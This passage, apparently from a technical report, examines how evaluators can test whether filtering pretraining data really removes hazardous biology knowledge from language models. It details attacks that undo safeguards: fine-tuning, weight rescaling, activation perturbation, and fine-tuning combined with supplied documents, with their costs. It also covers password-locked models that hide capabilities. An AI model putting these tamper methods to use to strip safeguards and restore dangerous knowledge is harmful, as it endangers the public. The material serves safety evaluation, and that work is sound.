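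Filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. However, larger models of every kind needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to their pretraining compute. So a developer can't assume that the compute needed for an attack will grow in proportion to pretraining compute.

Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Classifiers trained on the filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as those trained on the unfiltered models, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. This pattern fits missing knowledge better than suppressed knowledge, because a model can register text as unfamiliar without having learned what it means, but it needs some knowledge of medicine to separate its branches.

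*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from the work so far that filtering out whole scientific or engineering fields can produce durable safeguards, but filtering out more niche scientific topics does not. The results for medicine, a broad subject, may therefore be too optimistic for filters that target a narrow one, such as weapons-relevant biology.

### When a full-size twin costs too much

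A developer who can't pay for two full training runs can train filtered and unfiltered pairs at several smaller sizes and extend the trend. Exams are little use for the smallest pairs. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for exam scores to show whether filtering had worked. They instead measured how well those models predicted medical text, a more sensitive test but a less direct measure of what a person could do with the model.

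In experiments by Shilov and colleagues, the filter's effect grew steadily with model size, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter missed. They cite research on deliberately corrupted training data, which suggests that the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. A filter with 98 percent recall misses 200 of 10,000 dangerous documents and 20,000 of a million. If 200 documents are too few to teach the skill but 20,000 are enough, tests on a small model trained with the same filter will be falsely reassuring. To avoid this, the developer could train some small models on the number of missed documents expected in the full-size run, rather than only the same percentage.

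To convert a score into an amount of forbidden text, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of small, ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded how well each predicted Spanish. They could then match any other model's score to an equivalent amount of Spanish text. They did this for a model trained with gradient masking, which confines an unwanted subject to a small part of the network and deletes that part after training. The masking had missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, but the finished model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens. The same kind of comparison could help a developer who filters training data judge whether a low score reflects almost no exposure or a moderate amount.

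Another substitute is to train a copy of the filtered model further on the withheld documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports no measurable gap between a filtered model trained this way and the unfiltered model on held-out tests about viruses. The copy can show what the withheld documents add, and training it takes much less compute than a second pretraining run. It may still differ from a model pretrained on the unfiltered data, because it is trained on the withheld material late and in a concentrated form.

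### Separating recovered knowledge from new knowledge

If fine-tuning improves a filtered model's score, the model may already have had the knowledge, or the evaluator may have taught it during fine-tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that hidden and missing abilities can look identical before fine-tuning, and that both can improve with more data.

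Sometimes the fine-tuning is too limited to explain the knowledge a model shows afterward. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which an unlearned model scored 29.9 percent on WMDP-Bio. After fine-tuning on five examples from the data it was supposed to retain, it scored 62.4 percent, almost as high as before unlearning. Five such examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than 1,000 questions, so most of the knowledge must have been there already.

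With longer training, the evaluator needs a more careful design. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed one:

1. Collect facts that the model should lack and that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Split them at random into a training set and a test set.
3. Fine-tune the model on the training set.
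4. Ask it about the test set.

Learning that one event happened in 1948 doesn't tell the model the year of another, so if fine-tuning on one set of facts substantially improves its accuracy on a separate test set, the training has probably made it more willing or able to use facts it already held. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing, and applied the test to several unlearning methods, mainly on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

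If the original model scores 80 percent on four-choice questions, a model that only guesses will score about 25 percent, which is a recovery rate of 31 percent. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on made-up birthdays and then tried to remove them. For two of the unlearning methods, the recovery rate on these birthdays was below 35 percent, which may be little better than guessing. The researchers warn that testing on facts learned this late can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

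As a control, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays was trained on some and tested on the rest. It scored at most 31.2 percent, so knowing some birthdays helped little in inferring the others. Feng and colleagues later showed that such a control is necessary. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on questions about fictitious authors from a dataset newer than the model. Its accuracy improved significantly on questions about other fictitious authors, even though it could not have known anything about them. The questions evidently contained patterns that helped the model guess.

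The test needs little change to work on filtered models. An evaluator can take facts from the removed documents and fine-tune the filtered model on some of them. Invented facts in the same style serve as a control, and the unfiltered twin shows how a model scores when it already has the knowledge. The scores below are made up for illustration.

| Model and facts | Test facts before fine-tuning | Test facts after fine-tuning on others |
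|---|---|---|
| Filtered model, real facts | 26% | 33% |
| Filtered model, invented facts | 25% | 32% |
| Unfiltered twin, real facts | 58% | 64% |

The filtered model gains 7 points on the real facts, but it gains as much on the invented ones, so the improvement probably comes from learning the format. If its score on the real facts had risen to 55 percent, the evaluator would have strong evidence that the filter had missed the material or that later training had hidden it.

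The answer format can change the result of a test for suppressed knowledge. Feng and colleagues used an optimised string of text to attack an unlearned model, which then scored 53.9 percent on WMDP-Bio when it picked a letter but 26.3 percent when it had to write out its answer. They recommend reporting results for several formats and setting an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add to the model. They estimate that a 100-token string can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the correct answers behind a score of 55 percent. But this capacity doesn't explain how an attacker who tuned the string on fewer than ten questions would have got the answers to the rest.

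A negative result on held-out facts still does not prove that the knowledge is absent. Deeb and Roger note that a model could hide each fact in a separate place, so that uncovering some would leave the others hidden. They built a model that hid specific birthdays but still reported similar ones, and the test raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 percent. They are unsure whether the test would recover knowledge as easily if it were hidden in more natural ways.

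The method also doesn't work for skills. Practice on one programming problem helps with the next, so an evaluator can't build two independent sets. Excess description length, a measure from Donoway and colleagues, might help. It is the sum of (*ℓᵢ* − *L*) over all the training examples, where *ℓᵢ* is the model's error on example *i* just before training on it, and *L* is the finished model's average error on new examples.

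Suppose two models start by guessing on four-choice questions, an error of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.5 bits after 1,000 training examples. One improves steadily over the first 20 examples, then levels off, and absorbs about 15 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000 and absorbs about 750. Their final scores are the same, but the first model probably already had most of the skill. There is no agreed number of bits that separates suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can sometimes resolve a great deal of uncertainty, and that learning the answer format by itself causes rapid early improvement.

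### What relearning speed can and can't show

A simpler test measures how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to match an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues did this with 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. A model that had undergone unlearning matched the unfiltered one after 13 million tokens of biology text. A model trained without the biology articles took 85 million, and one trained without the medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well took 92 million.

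Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no reliable baseline, so a given number of steps can't show whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. For the Wikipedia models, the original training data provides a rough baseline. Biology made up 3.7 percent of its 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million. The filtered models needed more than 60 percent of that amount of biology text, while the unlearned model needed about 10 percent. The filtered models seem to have been learning most of the subject for the first time.

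The best comparison is a model known to lack knowledge of the subject. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn certain examples, which cut accuracy on those examples to about 50 percent. Further training on only the other examples brought it back to nearly 100 percent. A model trained from scratch without the unlearned examples stayed at 50 percent on them. The other examples therefore could not have taught this knowledge, so the unlearned models must have retained it.

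Language models rarely give such clean results, because related permitted knowledge makes a new subject easier to learn. A model trained on a lot of chemistry and ordinary biology may learn virology quickly even if its training data included no virology papers. Fast relearning therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was only suppressed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give an extreme mathematical example in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Their model predicts *a* × *x*, where *x* is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is always *x*. It starts with *a* = 0, so its output is always 0 and it holds no information about the task. The error is ½(*a* − 1)², so a single training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, after which every prediction is correct.

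Slow relearning is also ambiguous. In an experiment with a very small language model, Rosati and colleagues compared a version that had learned and then unlearned a task with one that had never learned it. The version that had unlearned the task needed about 252 steps to reach the target accuracy, while the other needed about 75. An evaluator who took slower relearning as a sign of absent knowledge would have misidentified which version had never learned the task. Some developers also train models specifically to relearn slowly, as in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026).

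An attacker may be able to remove such delays with little effort. Rosati and colleagues multiplied one group of weights by a constant and divided another group by the same constant. The changes cancelled out, so the model's answers stayed the same, but each training step had a different effect. One scrubbed model then relearned in 25 steps instead of 280. The same kind of rescaling narrowed or reversed the filtered model's advantage in a short attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models. The finding comes from a few runs with one simple training method, and Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering may still slow attacks. Still, an evaluator should try several training methods and rescalings and base the estimate on the fastest recovery.

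### Absent knowledge and unsafe models

Attackers don't care whether they have recovered old knowledge or added new knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, the more heavily filtered model caught up after training on 92 million tokens of biology and about the same amount of other text, which together equal roughly 5 percent of the text used in its pretraining. This does not disprove the original claim that the filtered model lacked most of the biology, but it would disprove a claim that nobody could teach it the biology with less than a tenth as much text as pretraining used.

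A developer might respond to a successful attack by pointing out that the attacker supplied all the dangerous material. That defends the knowledge claim, but it supports the cost claim only if the stated adversary could not have supplied the same material. If the material came from published papers, preparation and training may be the only real obstacles. If it came from classified documents or a private laboratory's data, the attack might provide little evidence of what an ordinary novice could do.

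The knowledge claim can also be false while the cost claim is true. A filtered model might retain some dangerous knowledge that no affordable attack could bring out. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety doesn't strictly require removing information, since making it too hard to reach may be enough. But the developer would then have a harder case to make, because a single cheap, undiscovered method might release the hidden knowledge.

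## Choosing the attacks

The attack set is the list of elicitation methods that an evaluator tries before accepting an inability claim. If a model has learned a dangerous subject but refuses to discuss it, every attack aims to bring out what the model already knows. An evaluator of a filtered model must also try to teach it the missing subject and give it the missing documents. A set containing only clever prompts would omit both methods, which a capable attacker would probably try.

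### The minimum set

| Attack class | What success would show about a filtered model | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | It had the ability but misread the task | Anyone |
| Optimised prompts | It kept some knowledge, or the prompt exploits the test format | Mainly people with the weights |
| Perturbed internal activations | The same, under a stronger attack | Only people with the weights |
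| Fine-tuning on harmless text | It had the knowledge all along, because the text could hardly have taught it | People with the weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Fine-tuning on the removed subject | How much data and training it takes to put the knowledge back | People with the weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Documents or search supplied at use | It can help without having learned the subject | Anyone |
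| Combinations | One attack removes an obstacle to another | Depends on the parts |

Worked examples and pasted documents matter for every model. An optimised prompt is a string, often gibberish, that a program adjusts until the model gives more correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues' version needs the model's next-token probabilities, which a closed interface may not reveal. An attacker needs the weights to change activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text.

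The developer of a closed model with no fine-tuning service should still test attacks on the activations and weights as well as prompts and documents, partly because someone may steal the weights, and partly because these attacks help to estimate what undiscovered prompts could do. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested the second point on 65 versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, each of which had undergone unlearning of hazardous biology. They ran five attacks on the prompt and six on the activations or weights. The better of two types of adversarial fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

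They then tried a private prompt attack from the UK's AI Security Institute, which most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. A fine-tuning result is therefore a cautious estimate of what new prompts might reveal, although it was too low for the other five models. Testing with prompts alone would have been far more misleading. The best version made with circuit breaking scored 26 percent on WMDP-Bio with no attack, 28 percent under the strongest prompt attack, and 66 percent under the strongest attack on its activations or weights. The original model scored 70 percent.

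Unlearned models had learned the biology before unlearning suppressed it. Fine-tuning a filtered model on the removed subject, by contrast, also adds knowledge, so the result may greatly overstate what any prompt could bring out. For a closed filtered model, fine-tuning on harmless text is probably a better guide to what undiscovered prompts could bring out. Che and colleagues found that models vulnerable to such fine-tuning also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks.

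### The Deep Ignorance models before attack

O'Brien and colleagues ran all seven classes of attack on their 6.9-billion-weight models. Their "strong" filter is the keyword-only recipe, and their "weak" filter is the milder recipe that added the classifier. For comparison, they also applied two safeguards to the finished unfiltered model: circuit breaking alone, and circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training. In latent adversarial training, the developer perturbs a model's activations to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them.

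The release page for the comparison model, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists the scores before any attack. Scores are percentages, and random guessing gives 25 on both versions of WMDP-Bio. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

| Model | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Answers scored separately (1,076 questions) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
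| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 54.1 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 | 56.4 |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.0 | 26.1 | 52.6 |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.8 | 24.0 | 56.6 |

The filtered models scored near chance when the test presented each answer separately. On multiple choice they scored 9 or 10 points above chance, well beyond the sampling error of about 1.6 points for 868 questions. Circuit breaking looked better than filtering on multiple choice, so an evaluator who stopped at this table might have preferred it, but fine-tuning later reversed that ranking.

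### How the test can mislead

A multiple-choice test partly measures skill at multiple choice, as the longest-answer shortcut on WMDP-Bio showed. The three language models that saw only the answer options did even better, scoring between 50 and 55 percent. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, whereas independent guessing would have produced only about 20 such questions.

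O'Brien and colleagues discarded those 405 questions to make the 868-question version. For the 1,076-question version, they instead dropped 197 questions that depend on seeing all the answer choices, such as those with an "all of the above" option, and scored each answer by the probability the model assigned it, adjusted for length.

Some of the 405 discarded questions did test biology knowledge, however. The unfiltered model scored 73 percent on them and the strongly filtered model 49 percent. Removing biology papers shouldn't lower a score by 24 points on questions that need no biology. Some of the correct answers given without seeing the question probably relied on knowledge of which option described something real. Dropping these questions makes the test stricter but may also discard evidence of what the filter missed, so an evaluator should report scores with and without them.

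A low score can also mislead, because the filter might have removed so many exam-like documents that the model was unused to the format. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had passed the keyword filter. Both models gained about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

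In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers so that they were wrong, then trained filtered models on the false versions. They hoped to lower the models' scores, but the scores often rose. False papers should not teach correct facts, so they suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the test. If an attack raises a score by a few points, the evaluator therefore can't assume that the model has gained or recovered dangerous knowledge.

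### Attacks on prompts and activations

The worked-example attack put 16 questions with their answers before each test question. Under this attack, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the circuit-broken ones.

Sixteen examples can change how a model answers, even though they can't teach it virology. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text filtered out. Worked examples got this model to comply with harmful requests much more easily than they did its unfiltered counterpart. The researchers suggest that filtering can keep out precise knowledge but not tendencies that don't depend on it, such as toxicity or willingness to comply. An inability claim that rests on filtering should therefore be about knowledge.

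In the optimised-prompt attack, a program searched for one prefix that improved the model's answers to 32 separate questions, then added it to every test question. The program never saw the test answers, so the prefix could not contain them. The filtered models resisted this attack better than the circuit-broken ones on average, especially when the test scored each answer separately. The search lasted only 20 steps, so a longer one might find a better prefix.

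The activation attack was similar but added a tuned disturbance at five depths in the network. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but failed when the test scored each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version, the model with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training resisted the attack better than the filtered models did.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the disturbance produced a general trick for choosing among options. For example, the disturbance might have strengthened a preference for longer or more specific answers, which would help even on questions the attacker had never seen. The trick would stop working if the model was given each answer alone, with nothing to compare it to.

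Faint knowledge could produce the same pattern. A model might remember just enough to prefer the right answer when it sees all four options together, but too little to find that answer probable when it sees that answer alone. An evaluator could test this by repeating the attack on questions about invented organisms, with similar clues in the options. If the score rose just as much, the improvement would be due to the clues rather than knowledge.

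### Fine-tuning attacks

Fine-tuning on harmless text requires no biological data, and its results are easy to interpret. When O'Brien and colleagues tried it, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. A substantial rise would most likely have meant that the filter had missed hazardous material.

The main attack was the 10,000-step fine-tuning run, which went twice through the hazardous papers that had supplied the filter's keywords, about 305 million tokens in all. Earlier published attacks of this kind used 3,000 steps or fewer. OpenAI reported extensive fine-tuning of its gpt-oss models but did not give the number of steps. The team ran the attack four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice training only a small set of added ones.

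Every model's score rose. The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of training, but the filtered models were still noticeably below it after 10,000 steps. This is a weaker finding than scores staying at chance. O'Brien and colleagues plotted these results as curves without printing the final scores. They claim "tamper-resistance", not "tamper-robustness", and expect that enough good data would defeat the filter.

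The attack was severe in one respect, because the test questions came from the same body of papers, but it was less thorough in others. O'Brien and colleagues reported results at a single learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, whereas *DETER* tunes that rate to strengthen the attack. They also think other tampering attacks would probably work better.

One candidate is the rescaling that Rosati and colleagues used, which changes how a model responds to training but not its answers. It takes a single pass over some of the weights and no data. The researchers fine-tuned the models on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps, with and without rescaling, and measured accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over three runs:

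| Model | Accuracy on held-out questions after the attack |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 42.7% |

The results support only part of Rosati and colleagues' claim that the original resistance was an artifact of how the model's weights happened to be arranged. Rescaling closed more than half of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, and three runs are too few to tell whether the remaining 6 points are real. The attack also ran for only a small fraction of the original 10,000 steps. But rescaling takes so little compute that the attack set for any open model should now include it.

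### Documents and combined attacks

To test whether the models could use hazardous documents, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers, with instructions to make each question hard for a non-expert alone and trivial for one with the abstract. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but when given them scored almost as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely stopped them from using the abstracts.

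The team then both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts. No safeguard withstood this, not even filtering and circuit breaking together. Probably, fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and the abstracts then supplied what the filter had kept out. An evaluator who tried the two attacks only separately would have missed this weakness.

The test resembles reading comprehension more than help with laboratory work. Each abstract contained the answer, as if the attacker had already found the right paper. Real searches return irrelevant and contradictory pages, so the result may overstate what a novice would gain. But it may understate what an expert would gain from a commercial product, because these models were not trained as assistants and could not follow instructions. A commercial assistant might read dozens of papers and compare them, so evaluators of such a product should give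 it real search tools and set tasks that require several documents.

Six classes of attack make 15 pairs, too many to test at full strength. The most useful pairs combine an attack that removes suppression with one that supplies knowledge. For an open model, the set should always include fine-tuning combined with documents. For a closed model without a fine-tuning service, the nearest equivalent is a jailbreak combined with documents.

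### Positive controls

A failed attack is informative only if it would have succeeded against a model that had the capability. Evaluators can check this with a positive control, a model they know has a hidden capability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. In tasks that required long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice exams took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Fine-tuning on one type of problem also recovered the ability to solve other types, including some that the researchers had hidden behind different passwords.

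The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples were often wrong, performance stayed below the model's true level no matter how many the researchers used. If the evaluators had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, rewarding the model for its better attempts often worked. An evaluator who can neither write nor recognise expert answers may therefore miss a hidden skill.

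In 2025, *The Elicitation Game* introduced a control that was harder to unlock because it hid the capability with a method based on circuit breaking. Prompting still revealed the capability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked, so an evaluator who had tried only prompting and steering would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

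An attack set that fails to recover a deliberately hidden capability cannot support a negative result. Suppose the unfiltered twin scores 60 percent on a test, and a copy of it scores 26 percent after an evaluator hides its knowledge of the dangerous subject. An attack set that raises the copy's score to 58 percent has recovered 32 of the 34 hidden points, or 94 percent. A second set that raises it only to 35 percent has recovered about a quarter. If the first set fails to raise a filtered model's score above 26 percent, that is substantial evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The same result from the second set is very weak evidence.

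The Deep Ignorance experiments included such controls, although O'Brien and colleagues presented them as competing safeguards. The circuit-broken models had learned from the full data, and fine-tuning easily recovered the suppressed knowledge. Worked examples did not recover it, and these models scored even lower than the filtered ones under that attack. The filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning is therefore much better evidence of missing knowledge than their resistance to worked examples.

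A planted capability may be easier to find than what a filter leaves behind. A password-locked model has a complete skill that the password turns on, which may be why a single example can unlock it. A filter that misses 2 percent of the dangerous documents may leave scattered facts, and recovering one may not help recover the others. The evaluator also knows how well the locked model can perform, and so when to keep trying, whereas nobody knows how much there is to find in a filtered model.

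On the other hand, filtering doesn't train a model to withhold the knowledge that remains, so a plain question might reveal it. Circuit breaking interferes with the model's use of what it knows. Attacks that can't undo circuit breaking might still find knowledge that filtering missed. But if they found nothing, that would be poor evidence that training hadn't suppressed the knowledge, and many commercial models have had refusal training as well as filtering.

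A closer control would imitate the filter's mistakes. The developer could put a known number of withheld documents back into the training data of a small filtered model, then check whether the attacks distinguish it from a model trained without those documents. Repeating this with different numbers of documents would show the smallest number the attacks can detect.

### When the set is broad enough

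An evaluator can reasonably stop adding attacks when four conditions hold:

- The set covers every class that the stated adversary could use, and also includes fine-tuning if the adversary couldn't use it.
- It includes a combination that both removes suppression and supplies documents.
- It recovers nearly all of the planted capability in at least two controls that hide it in different ways.
- An attack designed by an outside team, which the evaluators had not seen, does no better than the best attack in the set.

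The rule counts classes of attack because similar attacks tend to succeed on the same models. Che and colleagues tried 11 attacks and found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation in success. They also predicted a model's worst result under prompt attacks more accurately when they combined different families of attack. A tenth prompt wording therefore adds less evidence than a first fine-tuning attack. These results come from unlearned versions of a single model, and the patterns may differ in filtered models, where some attacks have to teach the model the subject.

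Evaluators can use an existing toolkit, *TamperBench* (2026), instead of building every attack themselves. It runs many attacks on a model's weights, including harmless and adversarial fine-tuning, under standard conditions. Some of the attacks are in other languages, which could expose documents that an English keyword list missed. The toolkit also checks whether the model is still useful afterwards, which matters because a damaged model can look safe. In the study by Che and colleagues, one unlearning method held WMDP-Bio scores to 36 percent under the strongest attack, but the resulting models struggled to write fluently.

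Attackers will still invent methods that no evaluator tried. The Deep Ignorance models had been public for more than a year when Rosati and colleagues described the rescaling attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the fine-tuning burdensome.

Filtering limits what a new attack can achieve, because an attacker has to get any missing knowledge from training data, documents, a search tool or the model's own reasoning about related science. New methods can make each of these easier, so even a claim that rests on a broad set of attacks needs a date.

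## Setting the elicitation budget

Since enough fine-tuning can probably undo any filter, an evaluator has to decide how much effort to put into attacks before accepting an inability claim. This elicitation budget covers compute, data, skill, time and the number of attempts. Reporting only one of these can mislead. For example, an attack of 10,000 fine-tuning steps on a model the size of the Deep Ignorance models costs about $42 in rented computing, so it is less severe than the step count suggests.

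### The five parts of the budget

Compute is the easiest part of the budget to price. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights, so training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. The longest attack on the Deep Ignorance models trained 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens, which comes to 12.6 exaFLOPs (12.6 billion billion operations). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* assumes that an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, rents for $4 an hour and runs at 34 percent of its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. On those assumptions, the attack takes one chip about 10 hours and costs about $40.

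The developer can supply relevant training data more easily than an attacker can obtain it. The developer already has the documents that its filter removed and can give them to the evaluator for free, while an attacker has to find such documents, judge which ones are useful and prepare them for training. An attack that fails even with the developer's removed documents is therefore stronger evidence of inability than one that fails with whatever the evaluator could find online.

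Fine-tuning a model requires skill mainly at the start. O'Brien and colleagues reason that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code, hardware and expertise to run a few thousand more. If so, a model that withstands 1,000 steps but not 5,000 is protected against almost nobody. The skill needed to start may also be falling. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a report from the AI policy institute GovAI, describes language models helping people to remove safeguards from open-weight biological models.

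An evaluator may have a few weeks to test a model before release, but if the weights are open, attackers have years and can use methods published in the meantime.

Attempts include repeated training runs and repeated uses of the attacked model. Training results vary with chance and with settings such as the learning rate, so the evaluator should report the best run and how many runs it took. Repeated use matters because, as *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) points out, misuse tolerates failure much better than legitimate work does. If a model gives a useful answer one time in a hundred, ten tries have about a 10 percent chance of producing one, and 200 tries have about an 87 percent chance. Extra tries only help attackers who can tell which answer is useful.

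### What it cost to restore knowledge of viral proteins

In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and several other institutions published the protein-model study, which measured the resources needed for recovery at several model sizes. The study used ESM-2, a family of models that learn from proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and an ESM-2 model learns by filling in amino acids hidden during training. After training, it can estimate how a mutation would affect a protein.

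The team defined six nested tiers of proteins, from broadest to narrowest:

- Tier 0: all viral proteins, plus close relatives from other organisms
- Tier 1: all viral proteins
- Tier 2: proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi
- Tier 3: proteins from viruses that infect humans
- Tier 4: proteins from viruses of particular biosecurity concern
- Tier 5: proteins from influenza A

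The study trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on the full data and on versions with one of the four broadest tiers removed. At 3 billion weights, its budget allowed this only for tiers 0 and 1. The filters were selective, since even tier 0 made up less than 5 percent of the sequences and removing it hardly changed the models' performance on non-viral proteins.

The filter's effect varied between families of viruses. The team compared the models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. At 3 billion weights, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation by 0.124. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the only one for which the team could be confident of any drop. It fell by 0.018 for the family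 that includes influenza. A developer who reported only the average would suggest that the filter had removed knowledge of influenza, when there was hardly any loss to recover.

The team then fine-tuned filtered models on the withheld viral proteins. A model counted as recovered at the first check where it did at least as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Because the checks were usually 500 steps apart, the fine-tuning needed for recovery is given as a range. The table shows these ranges for filling in hidden amino acids in one group of proteins, those from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria.

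| Model size (weights) | Compute to recover (exaFLOPs) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | about $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | about $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The last row shows the recovery that took the most compute in the study. Recovering the ability to predict the effects of mutations took less, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs at 3 billion weights, or about $16 to $23. At 650 million weights, performance on the pathogens of concern returned after 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, less than half the compute needed for the group in the table. An evaluator who reports the compute needed to recover every capability may therefore overstate the compute needed to recover the ones that matter to the safety case.

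These prices leave out the work of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most relevant sequences are public. The team trained each model only once and tried only one kind of attack, full fine-tuning on the removed families. They think cheaper attacks are plausible.

### Recovery without any of the removed data

The same team tested whether an attacker needs any viral data. They took their 3-billion-weight model trained without tier 0 and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, all of which the filter allowed. The model's average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model, which had scored 0.257 before any fine-tuning.

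However, the unfiltered model also improves when it gets the same training:

| | Filtered | Unfiltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.141 | 0.257 | 0.116 |
| After fine-tuning on non-viral measurements | 0.214 | 0.305 | 0.091 |

The gap to an equally trained twin shrank by only about 22 percent. Most of the improvement seems to have come from getting better at predicting mutations in proteins generally. On a second set of viral tests, chosen to share no proteins with the fine-tuning data, the attack closed 33 percent of the gap to the original unfiltered model and 20 percent of the gap to the equally trained twin.

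The right comparison depends on the claim. If the developer claims that the model lacks knowledge of viruses, the evaluator should compare it with an unfiltered model given the same further training, which separates what the filter removed from what the new training taught. If the developer claims that nobody can raise the model to a certain level of performance, the evaluator should use that fixed level. A score of 0.214 is just as useful to an attacker even if an unfiltered model would have scored 0.305. If the developer set the danger level at the unfiltered model's default performance, harmless data alone would have closed 63 percent of the gap between the filtered model and that level.

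Harmless fine-tuning is harder to interpret as a test for leftover knowledge if the permitted data teaches a related skill, because a rise in the score then doesn't show that the filter missed something. Encyclopedia text did not raise the Deep Ignorance models' scores on hazardous biology, but it taught no related skill.

### Why recovery estimates differ by a factor of thousands

In *DETER*, published in November 2026, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL tried to make the effects of filtering last longer by adding active suppression. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the text, from a collection of educational web pages. During pretraining, they followed every 50 ordinary steps with one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. To attack the finished models, they fine-tuned them on medical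 papers from the PubMed database until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

In a model with 1 billion weights, the attack needed 0.10 million tokens to undo filtering alone and 2.09 million to undo filtering with suppression. Suppression therefore increased the tokens needed about twentyfold, while making the model only slightly worse at predicting general text. But by the same arithmetic as before, the two attacks take about 2 seconds and 38 seconds on one H100, so suppression raised the price from a fraction of a cent to about four cents. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that both budgets are small in absolute terms.

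The Deep Ignorance attack used about 3,000 times as many tokens as undoing filtering took in *DETER*, and the filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one afterward. The table compares the experiments on the same price basis.

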